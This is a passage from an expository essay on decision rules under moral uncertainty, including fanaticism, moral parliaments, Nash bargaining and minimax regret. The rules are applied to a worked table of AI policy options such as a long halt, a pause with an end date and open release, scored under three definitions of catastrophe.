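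Removing options can also change the ranking. If only the long halt and open release remain, each view has one better and one worse option, so every method based on the spread of scores on the list ranks first the option favored by the views with more total credence. The halt then wins as long as curtailed potential has a weight below 0.5. Someone who gives it 0.45 would choose open release from the full list but the long halt from the list of two. With three options, pairwise choices can form a cycle, with B chosen over A, C over B and A over C.

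MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer *broad* normalisation, which averages a view's spread over every choice the person might ever face, because it avoids such circles and lets some decisions have higher stakes than others. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer the *narrow* version, which uses only the options available now. The broad version is very hard to use because nobody can work out where a pause in AI development ranks among all conceivable actions.

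*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a more general limit. Every normalisation is affected by irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one view dictate the result or sometimes chooses an option that every view ranks below another. Fixing $k$ in advance would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to choose its value.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Without normalisation, a view that almost nobody believes can decide the matter. Suppose someone has only 1% credence in the curtailed-potential definition and splits the rest equally between the other two. The long halt leads until $k$ reaches about 59, the pause leads from there to 66, and open release leads above 66. More generally, if the curtailed-potential definition has weight $p$, open release wins once

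$$k>\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At the rate of 1.25 million that came from counting lives, a credence of about one in 1.9 million is enough for a view to dominate the decision. This is *fanaticism*, in which a view held with tiny credence dominates a decision because it implies enormous stakes.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) illustrates fanaticism with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The first holds one person who is clearly in danger, and the second has a 50% chance of holding four people. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory that slightly favours the second room, scoring it −1 and the first −2. It gives 1% credence to a theory of duty that strongly favours the first room, scoring it −1,000 and the second −10,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are −11.98 for the first room and −100.99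 for the second, so the robot enters the first room, as the theory with 1% credence recommends. Szabo and colleagues also prove that this method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, is fanatical to the highest degree in their classification.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord disagree that high stakes should have less influence. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. That possibility would have dominated any calculation about the test until physicists had ruled it out, and nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed. They argue that a moral theory that claims high stakes should be treated the same way.

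But physicists could do calculations about the atmosphere, and we have no comparable way to rule out a high value of $k$. Suppose a person has 1% credence that $k$ is 1,000, 0.1% that it is 100,000 and 0.01% that it is ten million. These possibilities add 10, 100 and 1,000 to the average, so the least likely one matters most. The average keeps growing as we add more extreme possibilities, as long as credence falls more slowly than the stakes rise.

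MacAskill and Assadi's regress towards ever more extreme theories has the same form. It arises when people compare theories by variance or by a shared standard, such as the badness of a stubbed toe, because the best futures are then worth more on heavy-tailed views, on which they are vastly better than merely good futures. The expected value of the best future may then be infinite, like the expected payout of the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each coin toss. Range and best-to-zero normalisation avoid the regress by making the best outcomes equally good on every view.

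Infinite stakes create a worse problem. If a person gives some credence to a view on which an option is infinitely good and some to a view on which it is infinitely bad, the option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined. *Moral Uncertainty* acknowledges that this problem, if left unsolved, "simply breaks" the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

### Remedies

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that fanaticism also affects ordinary decisions under risk, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker tests this reply against the main solutions and finds that each either fails or creates a new problem.

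**Bounded value.** If the amount at stake were limited on every view, $k$ could not grow forever, but many views have no limit. If every happy life adds as much value as the one before, doubling the number of future people doubles the value an existential catastrophe would destroy. A person can adopt a bounded view, but as long as she has any credence in an unbounded one, it can still dominate the calculation. Baker considers the argument that moral theories must be bounded because rational people must have bounded preferences. He replies that it seems reasonable to value happy days of life equally however many there are, so nobody can be certain that the argument works.

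A risk-averse person might use Buchak's rule with squared probabilities. With 1% credence in curtailed potential, interpretability research now leads when $k$ is between about 73 and 8,700, and open release leads above that. The rule greatly raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. As Baker notes, a high enough claim about stakes will always overcome any risk adjustment that gives the improbable view some weight.

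A different kind of caution places the limit on the person's own scale. Baker's example converts each choiceworthiness score $x$ into

$$U(x)=100\tanh(x/100)$$

which is almost equal to $x$ for small scores and never goes above 100 or below −100. With 1% credence in curtailed potential, the long halt now leads however large $k$ becomes. Baker considers this a plausible answer, and it works even for infinite stakes.

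But it also hides large differences. Suppose the choice is only between the long halt and the pause, the definitions have equal weight, and $k$ is 1,000. Under the curtailed-potential definition, the halt scores −6,000 and the pause −1,000, but both convert to about −100. The halt then ranks first because of its small advantage under the other two definitions, even though it is far more harmful under the curtailed-potential definition. A higher limit would fix this case, but the same problem would recur at higher stakes.

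Baker's other objection is that a person who is unsure about morality should also be unsure how cautious to be. Far more depends on her choice under the rule without a limit than under the rule with one, and the gap grows with the stakes, so averaging over the two rules would bring fanaticism back. She could avoid this by accepting that she should follow the correct decision rule, whether or not she knows which one it is. Baker leaves that possibility open.

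Treating very small credences as zero would exclude the view with one chance in 1.9 million, but it wouldn't help with a view at 1% unless the cut-off were high enough to exclude views that many people take seriously. The rule would also treat a gamble with a tiny chance of doom and an otherwise certain gain of a penny as a free penny, which should alarm anyone worried about extinction. Other critics have shown that rules of this kind either recommend options that are never better and sometimes worse than another, or let a trader lead people through exchanges that leave them poorer.

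A related proposal is to ignore only what we know to be false. We may know that a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for our wallet is lying, but Baker doubts that we know high-stakes moral views to be false. Suppose someone dismisses every view with a $k$ of 1,000 or more as fanatical. She would have been just as ready to dismiss a view with a $k$ of 999.9999, which her own standard allows. Her belief could so easily have been wrong that it isn't knowledge.

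**Normalisation.** Variance normalisation over the five options stops fanaticism, because multiplying a column by any $k$ multiplies its standard deviation by $k$ too, so the two cancel. A view with 1% credence then has little influence, however high the stakes it claims. Baker objects that this also removes stakes that ought to matter. He imagines someone who gives equal credence to Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and to Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. Singer's view seems obviously to have more at stake, but normalisation gives both the same influence. The objection is strongest against the narrow version, because the broad version at least lets one decision matter more than another.

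Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average. One of their rules leaves out the most extreme scores before averaging, and another chooses the option with the highest weighted median, the score at which half the credence lies on either side. They prove that the median rule is never fanatical. In the worked table, however, it chooses the long halt for any $k$, even when curtailed potential has a weight of 0.49. Even for a person almost evenly split between the views, vastly higher stakes on one of them would not change the rule's choice.

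One could also accept fanaticism, but Baker thinks this would make finding the view with the highest stakes a top priority and lead philosophers to study comparative religion and mysticism. He concludes that it is hard to see how a rule based on averages could respond to large stakes without letting them decide the result. He counts this in favour of rules that don't average, including following one's favourite theory and letting representatives of each view bargain.

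## Bargaining between definitions in a moral parliament

Expected choiceworthiness requires an exchange rate between definitions, and nobody has a convincing way to set one. People with different values often reach agreements without one. A buyer and a seller, for example, can agree on a price without deciding whose happiness counts for more. Some philosophers have therefore suggested that a person who is unsure what matters should imagine representatives of each view negotiating, and do whatever they would agree on.

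### Delegates and votes

Bostrom sketched the moral parliament, which he was developing with Ord, in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person acts on the result. Delegates for an unlikely theory can still get their way on an issue they think is extremely important if they give up influence elsewhere. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might give part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

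Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could win every vote without bargaining. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the parliament always chooses the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

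*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this lottery *proportional chances voting*. Before the vote, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise.

In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to an absolute ban on eating pork. The theory she finds most credible recommends the pie. The linguine has the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. But Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably choose the curry, because 60 of its 100 delegates firmly oppose the pie and 10 firmly oppose the linguine, while none strongly object to the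 curry.

The parliament does less for minorities in the worked table. Suppose each definition has a third of the seats. The extinction and disempowerment delegates both want the long halt, and the curtailed-potential delegates want open release. Without a deal, the lottery has a two-thirds chance of choosing the halt and a one-third chance of choosing open release. On average, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 points under the extinction definition and 3.33 under the disempowerment definition, and raises it by 2.33 under the curtailed-potential definition.

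No mixture of the interventions would be better than the lottery for all three delegations. With weights of 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11 on the definitions, the long halt, the pause and open release each score 16/11, interpretability research scores 1 and no action scores 0. The lottery also scores 16/11, and no mixture can score higher. A mixture that was better for all three delegations would have to score higher than the lottery.

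The delegates therefore vote for their favourites, and the long halt wins with two-thirds of the votes. The curtailed-potential delegates expected to lose 2.33 points on average, but they lose 6. Believing in the lottery helps them only if someone can find a compromise, such as a halt redesigned to add 2 points of curtailed-potential risk instead of 6. Every delegation would prefer that halt to the lottery.

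Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament is better than expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises. Averaging across views tends to favour options that are excellent on one view and terrible on another. An option that is fairly good on both wins only for a narrow range of weights, as the pause did in the worked table. But whether a parliament would choose the pause depends on how its delegates bargain, which the parliamentary model does not specify.

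### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and use bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how people divide the gains from cooperation. They treat each moral theory as a bargainer. The *disagreement point* is what each bargainer gets if they make no deal, and nobody accepts a deal that is worse for them than that. If $u_i(a)$ is the value of option $a$ under view $i$, $d_i$ is the view's value at the disagreement point and $p_i$ is its weight, the bargainers choose the option that maximises

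$$\prod_i \left(u_i(a)-d_i\right)^{p_i}$$

This is a weighted version of the solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) sets out the four conditions from which Nash derived the unweighted version. Changing the units in which one bargainer measures value must not change the outcome. The bargainers must not choose an option if another is better for one of them and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen must not change the outcome.

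Because of the first condition, the solution needs no exchange rate. Multiplying every score under the curtailed-potential definition by a thousand multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Splitting a definition into two versions with the same scores also leaves the ranking unchanged if their weights add up to the original weight, because $x^{\alpha}x^{\beta}=x^{\alpha+\beta}$.

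Suppose that the definitions in the worked table have equal weights and that no action is the disagreement point, so every $d_i$ is zero. The curtailed-potential delegates will reject the long halt, because it would leave them 6 points worse off than no deal. They will also reject the pause by itself, and the extinction delegates will reject open release. But a mixture of the last two can suit everyone. If the pause has a share $x$ and open release has the rest, the three gains are $8x-4$, 2 and $5-6x$. The product is

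$$(8x-4)\cdot 2\cdot(5-6x)$$

which is largest at $x=2/3$. The Nash solution is therefore two-thirds pause and one-third open release, with gains of 1.33, 2 and 1.

We can check that no other intervention belongs in the mixture by dividing each intervention's three scores by these gains and adding the results. The total is 3 for the pause and for open release, 2.25 for interpretability research and 2 for the long halt. Adding a little of an intervention raises the product only if its total is above 3, so adding interpretability research or the long halt would not help.

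The mixture has an expected choiceworthiness of 1.44, compared with 2.00 for the long halt. The difference is the price of making every delegation better off than it would be with no action. Changing the weights moves the mixture only so far. As long as the disempowerment definition has a weight below one half, the pause's share is

$$\frac12+\frac13\cdot\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_C}$$

where $p_E$ and $p_C$ are the weights of the extinction and curtailed-potential definitions. The share always lies between a half and five-sixths.

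Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising the weighted product of the gains is the same as maximising the weighted average of their logarithms, so each extra point counts for less as a view's gain grows. The Nash solution is therefore risk-averse about moral uncertainty, although it judges gambles about facts by their expected value under each view. If two views have equal weights, it ranks an act with an expected gain of 1.5 under both above an act with an expected gain of 2 under one and 1 under the other. Expected choiceworthiness ranks the two acts equally if the views' scores are on a common scale.

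### What happens without a deal

When two companies fail to agree on a merger, they carry on as separate companies. A negotiation in one person's head has no such fallback, so somebody has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including doing nothing, giving each view the worst result it could get from any option, and letting a representative drawn by lot choose alone (a *random dictator*). The next table gives the Nash solution for four disagreement points, with equal weights.

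| If the delegates make no deal | Nash solution | Extinction | Disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 2/3 pause, 1/3 open release | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| A random delegation dictates | 2/3 long halt, 1/3 open release | 4.00 | 3.33 | −2.33 |
| Each delegation gets its worst result from any option | 58% long halt, 42% open release | 2.93 | 3.15 | −1.35 |
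| Each delegation gets its worst result from any efficient option | 2/3 long halt, 1/3 open release | 4.00 | 3.33 | −2.33 |

An option is efficient here if no mixture would be better for everyone. The pause appears only in the first row, where the curtailed-potential delegates can block anything that leaves them worse off than the baseline. In the second row, the random dictator's lottery is already efficient, so the delegates have nothing to bargain over.

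The first row favours delegates who find the baseline tolerable, though it may look neutral. If nobody intervenes, the risk of extinction stays at 12%. The extinction delegates badly want to avoid that, which weakens their bargaining position. A random dictator weakens the position of any delegation that would lose badly from another delegation's favourite option.

The last two rows differ only because of options that nobody would choose. Under the disempowerment definition, the worst option is no action, at 0, but the worst efficient option is worth 2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with Abdullah, a grantmaker with four applications. The fourth proposes injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals in search of a migraine treatment, and none of the views he takes seriously favours it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this application shouldn't change how he chooses between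 the other three. It could if the disagreement point depends on the worst of all the applications, which is a reason to look only at the efficient ones.

If a bargaining theorist chooses the disagreement point because it gives sensible results, the theory can't give those results much independent support. The choice matters here because it decides whether the deal includes a temporary pause or a ban with no end date.

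### Mixing interventions

The mixture of pause and open release could be interpreted as a lottery, which bargaining theory usually allows. A government would draw lots, with a two-thirds chance of a pause and a one-third chance of open release. The gains of 1.33, 2 and 1 are then expected values. If the draw selects the pause, the curtailed-potential delegates end up 1 point worse off than if nobody had intervened.

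The other possibility is to do some of each. That is realistic if people can divide the money or effort, if half as much has about half the effect, and if neither intervention interferes with the other. A foundation supporting two small research programmes may meet these conditions. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty probably won't, because a treaty that covers two-thirds of the world's data centres may achieve almost nothing. Pausing for some years and then publishing model weights is also possible, but that is a separate policy with its own effects, so it would need its own row in the worked table.

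The Nash solution is indifferent between splitting money and drawing lots for it if both have the same expected effects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people share this indifference. They imagine James, who can't decide between giving money to fight poverty and giving it to help animals. Many people in his position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money, and few would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to one cause. So the Nash solution doesn't really capture the appeal of splitting.

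If the government can neither split its budget nor draw lots, interpretability research is the Nash solution with no action as the disagreement point, because it is the only intervention that helps under all three definitions. It never ranks first by expected choiceworthiness, but the argument for rejecting it relied on a lottery, which this government can't hold.

Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest making choices between indivisible options as if by lottery, with each view's chance of deciding equal to its weight. The views' representatives can make contracts before the draw. In one example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and blocking either shaft would save the animals in it and drown the others. Blocking neither would save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On one view a canary matters as much as a giraffe, and on the other it matters a quarter as much. If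 the views have equal weights, the lottery is worth 15 giraffes on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to that before the draw.

Sometimes no such contract is available. Someone with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then have a 10% chance of drawing the option to push him. Kaczmarek and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to take the option most likely to be drawn, which means not pushing the man in this case and adopting the long halt in the worked table.

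### Splitting a budget by worldview

Kaczmarek and colleagues base their disagreement point on markets. Under their *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each view starts with a share of the person's resources equal to its weight, and its representative may spend that share without the others' agreement. If a donor is torn between deworming children abroad and supporting local soup kitchens, neither representative can offer the other anything, so the donor splits the money in proportion to the weights. By contrast, a donor who maximised expected choiceworthiness would normally give everything to one cause, unless extra money did less and less good there.

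A proportional split can also waste money. In another of their examples, Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. The first recommends funding fertility treatment and the second contraception. If she splits her money, the two grants cancel out. Both theories also assign some value to bed nets that protect children from malaria. Let $f$, $c$ and $m$ be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The values under the two theories are

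$$10f-10c+3m \quad\text{and}\quad -10f+10c+3m$$

Splitting the money evenly between fertility and contraception is worth 0 to each of the two representatives. Giving it all to bed nets is worth 3 to each, so they agree to buy bed nets.

The same thing could happen in AI policy. Suppose a foundation has $30 million, and spending it all on campaigning for one intervention would have the full effect shown in the worked table. If each definition controls $10 million, then $20 million goes to campaigning for the long halt and $10 million to campaigning for open release. If the campaigns don't affect each other and each dollar achieves as much as the last, the result is again 4, 3.33 and −2.33. But the two campaigns are likely to work against each other. If every dollar for open release cancels a dollar for the halt, the result is the same as spending only $10 million on the halt, which is 2.67,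 1.33 and −2. Spending all $30 million on the pause would give 4, 2 and −1, which is better under all three definitions.

Some large funders already split their budgets. The best-known example is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Under its policy of *worldview diversification*, it divides its credence between several worldviews, each a package of moral and factual positions, and gives some of its money to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues find the stated reasons for this somewhat imprecise and say only that the giving appears to be proportional to credence.

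A funder that adopted the marketplace version would need to consider where its worldviews conflict. Separate teams for AI safety and global health can mostly ignore each other, but two AI teams with different definitions of catastrophe could spend years undoing each other's work. The funder would also have to justify giving each view a share equal to its credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues base this on an analogy with property rights, but one could object that a theory of moral uncertainty should itself work out how much influence each view deserves.

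### One decision or several

The largest gains from bargaining may come from combining decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. She is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If the two decisions are combined, Jenny can let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, which satisfies the stronger preference of each theory.

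| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny makes the two decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which is worth 0 on average under both views. If she makes them together, the Nash solution is to let the two die and reduce extinction risk. This is worth 9 under both views, because it follows each view on the decision where that view has more at stake.

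An AI treaty might allow a similar trade. Extinction delegates could get a strict limit on the largest AI systems, and curtailed-potential delegates could get an early expiry date for the inspectors' powers. A parliament that voted on the limit and the inspectors' powers in different years could miss this deal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious problem. In principle, a person would have to consider every decision of their life at once, which is impossible, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem when the issues are separable, because adding up scores gives the same result whether Jenny decides them together or separately. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the later journal version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they instead find the bargaining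 approach neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they are able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should, but nobody has to consider a plan for the rest of their life because nobody can decide on one. This rule is sensible for an individual but harder to apply to a government, where a ministry may be able to decide on laboratory inspections while only the legislature can decide how long they last.

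Voting on questions one at a time can also produce cycles. Newberry and Ord describe three equally credible theories. The first ranks A above B above C, the second B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Combining the decisions removes the problem, but the more decisions a parliament combines, the harder it is to work out what the delegates would do.

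### Views with tiny credence

Bargaining is attractive partly because it resists fanaticism. A view doesn't get more delegates when its stakes rise, and multiplying its utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the Nash solution. Someone with a very small credence that insects are sentient wouldn't have to devote their life to insects just because there are about $10^{19}$ of them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the protection is incomplete. Suppose that view 1 has a high weight and prefers option $a_1$, while view 2 has a low weight and prefers $a_2$. If both views prefer $a_2$ to the disagreement point, the Nash solution is simply $a_2$ when

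$$\frac{p_2}{p_1}>\frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-u_1(d)}\cdot\frac{u_2(a_2)-u_2(d)}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}$$

This can happen even when $p_2$ is tiny if the disagreement point is terrible on view 1, because view 1's delegates will then accept almost any deal to avoid it.

A view with little weight can also have too much influence by blocking options. Suppose the curtailed-potential definition has a weight of 1%, the other two have 49.5% each, and no action is the disagreement point. The Nash solution is about 83% pause and 17% open release, with gains of 2.61 and 2 under the other two definitions and 0.04 under curtailed potential. The long halt would be worth 8 and 4 under the other two, which together have 99% of the weight, but the curtailed-potential delegates reject it. They would have the same veto at any weight above zero, even one in a billion.

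Choosing a dictator at random removes the veto. If the curtailed-potential definition has a weight of 1%, open release has a 1% chance and the long halt has the other 99%. The results are 7.88, 3.98 and −5.89.

Bargaining can also give too little weight to stakes. In a single choice, the Nash solution gives a view no extra influence even when vastly more is at stake on it, and some people will think this is wrong. Higher stakes help the view only if the parliament considers several issues together and delegates can concede the ones they care less about. Newberry and Ord accept this drawback to some extent. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, be too timid to pursue large gains, or produce circular preferences.

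### Simulated parliaments

Researchers have tried several of these rules in software. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested their learning agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem. One of their methods gave each ethical theory a limited number of votes to use over the course of a task, and the theories' voters learned to compete. This method, called Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and is distinct from Nash's bargaining solution. It tended to ignore how much was at stake and to miss compromises, because the voters could not make deals. They also tried voting with preferences normalised by variance, which handled both problems better. Their agents were tiny by today's standards, so the experiments are weak evidence of how current AI systems would behave.

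The research organisation Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool for donors. A user chooses a set of *worldviews*, gives each one delegates according to their credence in it, and selects from 19 invented charitable projects. The tool describes a worldview by its position on five dimensions: which creatures matter, when they live, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes life good, and how much risk to take. It describes a project by how its benefits are distributed across these dimensions, how large they would be if it succeeded, and its chances of failing or backfiring. From these descriptions, it scores each project under each worldview. The user then chooses a rule for turning the scores into an allocation of money.

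Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool, classifies following one's favourite theory and using social welfare functions as non-democratic methods, and voting and bargaining as democratic ones.

To compare the rules, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Two-thirds of the delegates represented forms of utilitarianism, in line with the 67% of respondents who chose it in a 2019 survey. The nine projects covered global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes, and one concerned AI.

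| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Strongly favours projects on global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Funds shrimp welfare and the AI project |
| Ranked-choice voting | Funds shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Spreads money across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | Spreads money very widely |
| Nash bargaining | Spreads money very widely, much like the marketplace |

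Part of this pattern comes from the rules. Delegates in the ranked-choice vote choose between projects, so one project always gets all the money. The tool also assumed that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last, which encourages splitting the money, but Rethink Priorities reports that the general pattern holds without this assumption.

Factual assumptions mattered as much as values. The Cassandra Fund is a hypothetical project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. When every worldview had the same number of delegates, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers made its benefits ten times as large, it did well under the first two but still not under approval voting. Multiplying all of a worldview's scores by ten would not have changed the Nash result, but the researchers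 raised the score of only one project.

The tool also offers maximin, but the six-way comparison doesn't include it. In a separate discussion of how much people value saving lives, Rethink Priorities considers a minority who think that no amount of income is worth a life. This minority would have very little influence if the parliament used the median valuation, but potentially much more under a worst-case rule, expected choiceworthiness or approval voting.

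These exercises don't test the hardest cases in AI policy. The AI project is compared with shrimp welfare and tuberculosis treatment, and the parliament doesn't have to choose between a halt in AI development and open release. A user could add both as projects, but would have to supply estimates of how each affects the different kinds of catastrophe. The researchers found it hard to agree on the settings even for their invented projects. In a later exercise on public health, Rethink Priorities gave all the projects benefits of similar size so that users could focus on differences in values.

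## Minimax regret and worst-case rules

Averaging and bargaining both need a weight for each definition of catastrophe. Someone without weights she trusts can instead compare how badly each option might turn out. The simplest way is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst score across the definitions is highest. Another is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest regret across the definitions is smallest. An option's regret under a definition is the gap between its score and the best score any available option gets under that definition.

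If $u_i(a)$ is the value of option $a$ under definition $i$, the two rules are

$$\max_a\ \min_i\ u_i(a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_a\ \max_i\ \Big[\max_b u_i(b)-u_i(a)\Big]$$

Neither formula uses weights. The statistician L. J. Savage set out minimax regret in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has long argued for using it in public policy.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, complains that analysts often get precise predictions from assumptions that nobody has good reason to believe. He would rather make weaker assumptions that only place a policy's effects within a range, and choose with that range in view. Even without credible probabilities to average over the range, a planner can look for a policy whose maximum regret is small. Such a policy would be "uniformly near optimal", meaning that it falls only a little short of the best choice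 whatever the truth is. Maximin offers no such assurance because it doesn't account for how much better another policy could have done.

### Running the rules on the worked table

The best scores are 8 under the extinction definition, 4 under disempowerment and 5 under curtailed potential. An option's regret under each definition is the best score minus the option's own score.

| Option | Worst score | Regret: extinction | Regret: disempowerment | Regret: curtailed potential | Largest regret |
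|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | −6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Pause with an end date | −1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Open release | −4 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Interpretability research | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| No action | 0 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Interpretability research ranks first under maximin because it is the only option that helps under every definition of catastrophe. Under minimax regret, the pause ranks first and interpretability research is a close second, because choosing interpretability research would give up 7 of the 8 points by which the pause would reduce extinction risk.

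Maximin favours inaction whenever every intervention might do harm. Without interpretability research on the list, a maximin planner would do nothing, even though the pause removes 4 points of extinction risk and adds only 1 point of curtailed-potential risk. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that in a broad class of problems a maximin planner keeps the status quo regardless of the data. Worst-case reasoning can also favour action. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used data from Head Start, an American preschool programme. A standard method assigned no children to the programme, but their worst-case method assigned places to children from poorer families.

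Maximin also depends on the baseline. The scores above are changes from what would happen without an intervention. If a planner compares total risks instead, every option scores worst on curtailed potential, which includes the other two catastrophes. She would then choose open release, with a total risk of 25%, in effect following the widest definition. Regrets stay the same either way because the baseline cancels out in the subtraction.

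Planners who follow these rules still have to decide which definitions to list, and that choice influences the result much as weights would. Every listed definition counts fully, even if its credence is one in a billion, and the rest are ignored. Dropping the curtailed-potential definition would leave the long halt with no regret, and dropping the extinction definition would make open release the winner, with a largest regret of 2. However, listing open release twice or splitting a definition into two versions with the same scores does not change the result.

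Manski's best-known result concerns mixtures. Suppose a health service must choose between treatments A and B without knowing which is better. Let $M(A)$ be the most by which A might beat B, and $M(B)$ the most by which B might beat A. To minimise the largest regret, the service should give B to a fraction

$$\delta=\frac{M(B)}{M(A)+M(B)}$$

of its patients and A to the rest. It is then certain to give some people the worse treatment, but it can't give the worse treatment to everyone. Some people object that this treats equal patients unequally. Manski replies that every patient has the same chance of getting each treatment beforehand, and that the service can learn from the results.

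If the only options were the long halt and open release, $M$ would be 12 for the halt and 11 for open release. The formula would then give 52% halt and 48% open release, with a largest regret of 5.7. For the full table, the best mixture is 6/7 pause and 1/7 open release, which lowers the largest regret from 6 to 5.1. But governments can't halt AI for only half of humanity, so the mixture would have to be a lottery or a split budget, which has the same difficulties as in bargaining.

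### Options that nobody chooses

If the long halt became impossible, perhaps because a major power refused ever to sign, the minimax regret choice would change, even though the long halt was not that choice. The best available score for extinction would drop from 8 to 4, and for disempowerment from 4 to 2. The largest regret for interpretability research would therefore fall from 7 to 4. The pause's largest regret would stay at 6, because it comes from the comparison with open release under the curtailed-potential definition. Interpretability research would then rank first, and even no action, at 5, would rank above the pause.

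Removing open release as well reverses the order again.

| Options available | Largest regret, pause | Largest regret, interpretability research | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, interpretability research, no action | 2 | 3 | Pause |
| The same, plus open release | 6 | 4 | Interpretability research |
| The same, plus open release and the long halt | 6 | 7 | Pause |

As the list grows, the choice between the pause and interpretability research changes twice, even though their scores stay the same and neither added option is ever chosen.

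Many decision theorists count this dependence on the list of options as a fault. A campaigner who wanted a pause could improve its chances by keeping a permanent halt under discussion, even if no government would consider one. An opponent could hurt the pause's chances by persuading everyone that a halt was impossible. Mixtures reduce the problem but don't remove it, since taking the long halt off the list still lowers the pause's share of the best mixture from 6/7 to 4/7.

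A defender of minimax regret can answer that regret is supposed to depend on what else was possible. Cutting extinction risk by 1 point is a worse result when a cut of 8 was available than when the largest possible cut was 4. A government also chooses from one actual list of options, and it may not care whether it would have chosen consistently from lists it never faced.

This seems right for options that are available. It doesn't help when people disagree about which ones are, as they do in AI policy. Whether a worldwide halt is feasible depends on what several governments would agree to and could verify. An analyst who isn't sure can apply the rule with and without the halt, but if the results differ, she has to judge whether the halt is feasible some other way.

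### Why regret still needs a common scale

Minimax regret needs no weights, but it still needs exchange rates, because finding an option's largest regret means comparing a shortfall under one definition with a shortfall under another. If a point of curtailed-potential risk matters twice as much as a point of extinction risk, every number in the curtailed-potential column doubles. The largest regrets become 22 for the long halt, 12 for the pause, 12 for open release, 8 for interpretability research and 10 for no action, so the rule selects interpretability research.

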